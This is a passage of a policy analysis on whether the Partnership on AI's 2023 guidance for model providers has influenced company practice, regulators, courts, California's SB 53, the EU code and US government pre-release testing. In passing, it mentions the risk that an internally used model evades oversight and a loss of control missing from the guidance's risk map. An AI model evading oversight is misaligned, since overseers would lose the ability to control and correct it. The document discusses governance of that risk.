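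Labour-market disclosure is the most promising candidate so far for a practice that the guidance influenced. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on how people use Claude for different kinds of work, which resembles the Partnership's guideline on measuring severe effects on jobs and sharing the results. An obvious alternative explanation is that such research also attracts policymakers and business customers. The Partnership praised the Index as an example of leadership but did not claim to have inspired it. The guideline also calls for consulting affected communities about thresholds for disclosure, which a usage study alone doesn't do.

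Environmental reporting is a better test of whether the guidance had a broad effect. Disclosing environmental impacts is a baseline practice that outsiders can see, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the White House commitments that required it. The average score that Reuel and colleagues recorded for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later. After a slight recovery in 2024, it fell to 0.18 by the third quarter of 2025. A sustained rise after October 2023 would have been some evidence that the guidance had an effect. One interviewee thought companies stayed silent because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

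That is fairly strong evidence against a large effect on this subject. It is weaker evidence about practices such as internal testing, where the guidance could have changed developers' conduct in ways that nobody outside their organizations has measured.

Better evidence of adoption would come from inside companies. The most convincing would be a dated record of the old procedure, the staff's comparison of it with the guidance, and the change they made. Interviews with several employees could support that record, particularly if they included former employees with no reason to flatter the company. For example, an internal memo from early 2024 that raised annotators' pay and cited the Partnership's living-wage guideline would show more about adoption than another survey of public reports. Companies rarely publish such memos, but they could release a short account without revealing trade secrets,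 as supporters of the Synthetic Media Framework did.

### The Global AI Progress Hub

The Partnership may soon collect more evidence of this kind. On 6 July 2026, at a United Nations meeting on AI governance, it announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a digital platform where organisations can document their efforts to make AI trustworthy and the effects of those efforts. The public should be able to use the platform from spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said the field had enough principles but lacked "proof". The Partnership also announced an annual report, "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress", that will assess the information on the platform.

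The Partnership named BBC StoryWorks and a series by the think tank New America on AI for "middle powers" as early contributors, and neither is a major model provider. The Partnership calls the annual report independent, but its partners are helping to pay for the two projects, and some of those partners are the companies whose conduct most needs checking. Organisations will also describe their own actions, so a provider that did well on user feedback in a given year but badly on incident reporting might submit only its work on user feedback.

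The Partnership could reduce that problem by publishing a fixed list of questions and showing which ones each company left blank. It has not announced whether the Hub will cover the 22 guidelines. If it does, it would be especially useful to also ask providers when they began each practice and which law, customer, competitor or document prompted it. Companies might give flattering answers to the second question, but outsiders can often check a starting date.

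## Whether governments, regulators and courts treat it as good practice

The 2023 guidance could carry legal weight even though few organisations have adopted it. A regulator or court can hold a company to a precaution that most of its competitors neglect, and may use a voluntary document to decide what that precaution should have been. The guidance's weight depends on whether the law gives it any standing and who has the power to recognise it.

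### Recognition by a regulator

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, has published an unusually explicit account of how guidance comes to be treated as good practice. The account covers factories and building sites rather than AI models, but its method could apply to almost any risk.

Employers must often reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes this as comparing the danger with the effort and expense of reducing it. Making that judgement each time would be slow, so in most cases inspectors refer to existing good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE itself has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law. A document therefore needs the regulator's acceptance to become good practice,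 even if eminent people wrote it or many firms follow it.

| Source | Standing with HSE |
|---|---|
| Approved codes of practice | Recognised, with special legal status |
| HSE's own guidance | Recognised |
| Guidance from other government departments | HSE may recognise it |
| Standards from bodies such as ISO | HSE may recognise them |
| Guidance agreed by a body that represents an industry or occupation | HSE may recognise it |
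| Unwritten but well-established practice | HSE may recognise it |

The special status of an approved code can shift the burden of proof to the employer. If a prosecutor shows that an employer ignored the relevant part of the code, the court will find the employer at fault unless the employer can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

The Partnership on AI does not clearly belong to any category on this list. It is neither a government department nor a standards organisation, and HSE's examples of representative bodies are trade federations, professional institutions and sports governing bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, looks more like a trade federation than the Partnership does. On a literal reading, the involvement of people from outside the industry could even count against the 2023 guidance. But those are only examples, and HSE also says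 good practice comes from discussion with stakeholders, which is close to how the Partnership worked.

HSE also expects good practice to make clear when it applies, take account of what is technically feasible, and favour removing a hazard or controlling it at source over relying on procedures. The 2023 guidance does reasonably well on the first point because it has separate lists for different models and releases. It does worse on the last because, although restricting access to a model controls the danger at source, most of the 22 guidelines are about testing, documentation and reporting. However, an AI provider has fewer physical safeguards to choose from than a chemical plant.

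HSE treats recognised good practice as a minimum and normally uses "best practice" to mean something above what the law requires. It does not normally accept a lower level of protection, and an employer that uses another method has to show that the risks are no greater. Even full compliance may not be enough where one accident could hurt many people and the good practice doesn't fully cover the situation. The employer then has to look for further measures and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. If a regulator treated frontier models this way, a provider that had followed all 63 baseline practices for restricted access would still have to consider loss of control, which is missing from the Partnership's risk map.

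According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, good practice may not exist for some hazards and may be too narrow for others. Most guidance for onshore industries, for example, does not deal adequately with risks to the public.

HSE's account is old, and it is part of the guidelines for inspectors that HSE (2025) is reviewing. HSE has said it doesn't intend to change the principles of the wider framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

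### Custom in American negligence cases

An American court usually considers the question after someone has been hurt. A person who sues a company for negligence has to show, among other things, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have and that this caused the harm. Common practice in the trade is evidence of reasonable care but does not decide the case.

The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. According to H2O's online casebook entry on the case, two barges sank in a storm while under tow, and the cargo owners sued the tugboats' owners. The tugs had no working radios, and the cargo owners offered evidence that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the weather reports.

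The tug owners could point out that hardly anyone in the business supplied radios. According to the part of the opinion reproduced in Whitney's course materials, *Economics 319*, only one line did so, while the others relied on the crew's own sets, which were "partly a toy". But an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the court held the tug owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

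Courts still use the rule. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), a page that collects later citations, includes a New York case from 2000 about a temperature-controlled shipment. In that case, an expert witness conceded that a trucker could not ignore the temperature instructions just because the bill of lading omitted them.

Pratt and Tanjaya found that none of 12 AI providers systematically reported incidents to a third party. A provider could cite that finding to show that it had behaved like the others, but under the rule a court could still decide that they had all been careless. A provider that had followed every line of the 2023 guidance could also lose if the guidance had missed an obvious precaution.

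Suppose a provider releases a frontier model without any outside evaluation, and criminals use it to shut down a water company's computers. If the company sued, its lawyers could offer the 2023 guidance as evidence that by October 2023 people in the field, including employees of eight AI companies, thought outside evaluation was workable. Like the example of the one careful tug line in 1932, the guidance would serve to prove that the precaution was known and available, though not that it was common.

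The provider would reply that the guidance is voluntary, that contributors' employers never endorsed its contents, and that it doesn't specify how long an evaluation should last. The judge would have to decide whether to admit the document, and a jury might give it little weight. The water company would also have to prove that an evaluator would probably have found the problem and that the provider would have acted on it. The company might lose earlier if a court decided that the provider owed it no duty of care when criminals had directly caused the damage.

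### What California's law asks developers to explain

A statute can also direct companies to outside documents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies its heaviest duties to "large frontier developers". Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, effective 1 January 2026, each of them must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

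This is a duty to explain. The section names no standard, does not define "industry-consensus", and doesn't require a developer to follow any particular text, so the developer can choose its documents. A developer could probably satisfy this item by describing how it uses a NIST framework and the Frontier Model Forum's reports, without mentioning the Partnership on AI.

But the law can make the guidance's recommendations binding on a large developer that writes them into its own framework. The California Legislature requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If a large developer's framework says it will give outside evaluators the access, computing resources and time that the 2023 guidance recommends, the developer has a legal duty to provide them. The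 guidance itself carries no penalty for ignoring that recommendation.

The developer can still change its framework, and the section doesn't require anyone to approve the change. But the developer must publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. A developer that wants to be free to change its practices may therefore prefer to cite outside guidance in vague terms, or not at all.

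SB 53 also now goes further than the guidance on models that stay inside the company. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months by default. The Partnership's lists for these closed models include no comparable reporting.

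In the findings that introduce *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. This is close to the language of negligence, but it is a statement of purpose and creates no separate duty to follow outside guidance.

California's approach has spread. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the Californian model as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government the power to check their claims. One of the choices it lists for California in implementing the law is how detailed the safety frameworks should be. If officials insist on detail, developers may have to say which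 practices they took from which documents instead of referring vaguely to "best practices".

A separate law, SB 813, comes closer to the *T.J. Hooper* rule. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that it creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The criteria for approving auditors are due by 1 May 2027. The auditors will need a standard to audit against, and they could realistically use the 2023 guidance, although its undefined terms would give them trouble.

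California may not rely on voluntary documents for long. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop recommendations on subjects such as compulsory independent verification and emergency shutdown. The governor's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents the next steps as leading to mandatory safety standards. Moses wrote that, as of that week, no California rule set a substantive standard that a frontier model had to meet before release.

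### Whether a mixed text can be an industry consensus

It is unclear whether SB 53's phrase "industry-consensus" covers documents that companies write with outsiders. It could mean that companies agree on a practice, whether or not others also agree. On that reading, the 2023 guidance has a fair claim to the term, because employees of eight companies helped draft it and Srikumar called it consensus-based.

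The phrase could also mean a consensus that the industry has formally reached. The guidance would be hard to describe that way, because no company signed it and it carries a disclaimer against attributing its contents to the contributors' organisations. A company that didn't want to follow the guidance could quote that disclaimer.

A third possibility is to look at what companies do, in which case only some practices would qualify. Providers of restricted models generally monitor for abuse, for example, but hardly any of them publish their environmental impacts.

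The first reading seems the most natural, and a developer can adopt it in its own framework without a court decision. But it fits individual practices much better than the whole document. The guidelines that most suggest outside influence, on data workers' pay and severe job losses, are the hardest to describe as an industry consensus. They also fall outside SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk. So any independence the guidance gained from mixed authorship helps little under this law, and may slightly weaken its claim to represent the industry.

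Parts of the guidance might qualify more easily under the law's other two categories if a standards body adopted them. No one would need to show that a national or international standard represented the industry, and standards bodies commonly include people from outside the industry.

### The European code as an approved benchmark

The European Union has given a code of practice the kind of status that the Partnership's guidance lacks. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers can rely on an approved code to show that they meet their duties until European standards are available. Those that choose another route have to show the Commission that it is adequate. An employer that departs from one of HSE's approved codes is in a similar position, although the British rule applies in a prosecution and the European one in dealings with a regulator.

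According to the Partnership on AI's latest annual report, the EU's AI Board and the Commission have approved the code for general-purpose models, confirming that it meets the Act's requirements. A provider that signs and follows the code can therefore cite a document the regulator has already accepted. A provider that follows the 2023 guidance instead would have to explain, practice by practice, how the guidance satisfies the law. This would be hard for incident reporting, because the Partnership set no deadlines for it.

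The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", and a provider or the regulator could also cite an outside document such as the guidance as evidence of what that is. But the guidance is an awkward choice because the European code defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice, while the Partnership offers its baseline as a minimum and has not revised it since 2024.

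The Partnership may have had more influence through the code itself. Its annual report lists "Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice" among the year's policy work, and one member of the 2023 working group became a vice-chair for the safety chapter. Any ideas from the guidance that reached the code this way now have legal weight because the Commission approved the code, and a provider could follow them without having heard of the Partnership.

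### Listing, citation and reliance

An official body can list a document, cite it or rely on it, and these carry very different weight. Listing a document tells readers that it exists. Citing it means using it as a source for some point, perhaps a minor one or one the body rejects. Relying on it means the body reached a decision partly because of the document, for example by accepting compliance with it as proof of reasonable care.

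The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the guidance in its online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. The entry describes the guidance in the promotional style of the Partnership on AI's own website, and its section for examples of how organisations have used the guidance is empty. According to a disclaimer, the OECD and its members have "not vetted or endorsed" the tools in the catalogue. The entry makes the guidance easier to find, but a provider could not honestly present the listing as international approval.

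The evidence of citation concerns Pratt and Tanjaya's 2025 progress report, not the 2023 guidance. According to the Partnership on AI, a NIST report cited the progress report, which mainly records what providers were doing after release. A government agency can use such findings without accepting the 22 guidelines as a standard.

The Partnership's annual report mentions only one official citation, which is of the progress report, although the Partnership had good reason to advertise any citation of the guidance. This suggests that official citations of the guidance are rare, but the evidence is weak because the annual report is short and covers a single year.

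A reference to the guidance by another American agency, the British government, the EU AI Office or a party to a lawsuit would need the same scrutiny. If a plaintiff's lawyer cites the guidance in a complaint, that shows only that the lawyer thought it useful. A judge who mentions it while summarising the complaint is not endorsing it. The guidance gains authority when a judge uses it to explain why the provider should have done something, though the decision may bind few other courts.

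Partner organisations have also sought official recognition for their ideas directly. Two partners of the Partnership on AI, Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, commented jointly on NIST's draft guidance about misuse of foundation models. They asked NIST to recommend that developers consult social scientists, public health experts, advocacy groups and likely targets of misuse. They also objected that the draft excluded bias and discrimination, which could lead developers to treat misuse against marginalised groups as less important. If NIST accepted such a request, the recommendation would carry more legal weight than the same words in the 2023 guidance, because it would come from a government body. If NIST refused, the document that courts and regulators were most likely to consult could omit subjects that a multistakeholder group had agreed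 to include.

### How the guidance performs as a benchmark

The British, American and European approaches suggest five tests, which are not equally important.

| Test | In the guidance's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of consensus | Staff of eight companies and five institutes helped draft it | No provider signed it, and Chinese providers had no seats |
| Precision | Separate lists for different models and releases | Providers set many of the thresholds themselves |
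| Currency | Still covers subjects that newer texts omit | No change to the guidelines since 2024 |
| Evidence of use | Providers conform to some practices | Hardly any change can be traced to it |
| Recognition by an authority | A listing by the OECD | The listing disclaims endorsement, and the NIST citation is of a different report |

Recognition by an authority matters most because it can make up for weaknesses on the other four tests. HSE could recognise a little-used document if it described an effective way to control a risk, and the European Commission approved its code before providers had much experience of following it. Without recognition, the other tests only help a lawyer argue about how persuasive the guidance is.

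The case for using the guidance as a benchmark is strongest for models released in 2024 or early 2025. SB 53 and the final European code did not yet exist, so a court deciding what a careful provider would have done then would have few detailed public documents from the period to consult. The guidance is one of them. It was written for model providers, and staff from several of them took part in developing it. Lawsuits often come years after the events, so a court could still use the guidance this way.

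Some of its practices also appear in documents by other kinds of authors. The Berkeley profile and the European code both call for outside evaluation, with qualifications, and SB 53 makes large developers describe their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A precaution on which companies, academics and governments broadly agree is easier to defend as reasonable than one found only in the Partnership's text. (The agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, since some of the same people worked on several of these documents.)

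However, a company should be able to know in advance what a benchmark requires. The Partnership wrote that the guidance was not a comprehensive set of instructions, and a provider could fairly complain if a court later treated it as one. A provider that gave evaluators a week could not have known whether that was "sufficient". If companies expect plaintiffs to use a voluntary document against them, their lawyers may also tell employees to oppose every firm commitment in the next one, or to stay out of the drafting altogether.

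A weak benchmark could also harm the public. A provider might write a pre-systems card, show it to nobody, and tell a jury that it had met a standard endorsed by academics and civil-liberties groups. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the jury could find that standard too low, but jurors would need other evidence of what the provider should have done, because few would know enough about AI to judge that themselves.

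On balance, the guidance works better as evidence about particular precautions than as a benchmark for a provider's overall conduct. Its advice on outside evaluation could help show that such evaluation was a known and practical precaution. Its advice on when to release a model is too open-ended to be of much use to a court, because the provider chooses the conditions for release.

### Government testing since June 2026

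The United States government has since begun to deal with frontier developers directly. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), came into force on 2 June 2026. It calls for classified tests of models' advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST, which usually develops technical standards in public, has only a consulting role.

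The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the review as voluntary. In practice, companies have had strong reasons to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a wider release.

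The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The Center is a firm critic of President Trump, but the sequence of events supports much of the argument. Just Security, a legal publication, pointed out in June that a compulsory scheme would need a basis in statute, which the order doesn't claim, and predicted that courts would quickly block a scheme that lacked one. That is probably right about a formal permit system, but courts offer less protection to a company that agrees to an informal request, because there may be no order to strike down.

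This leaves the 2023 guidance with much less influence over release decisions where hacking abilities are the concern. A provider deciding whether to launch a model will care far more about a government request than about a recommendation to "err towards" staged rollouts. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 was in line with that recommendation, but OpenAI gave the government's request as its reason, so this is a clear example of a company conforming to the guidance without adopting it.

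A developer might also tell a court that the government had examined its model before release and had not objected. That could persuade a jury that outside evaluation under the guidance was unnecessary. But the order describes tests of hacking ability, and passing them is poor evidence that the developer took care over other dangers, since the model could still leak private information or give dangerous medical advice.

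The government's framework is also secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published it and that it was unclear which models it covered. A court can't easily compare a provider's conduct with a standard that the public and most companies can't read, and a smaller developer can't follow a standard it has never seen. Public documents are still needed, especially on subjects the federal tests don't cover, such as documentation for downstream developers, the treatment of data workers and the reporting of incidents after release. However, providers have done little on several of these subjects, and the guidance on them is least precise.
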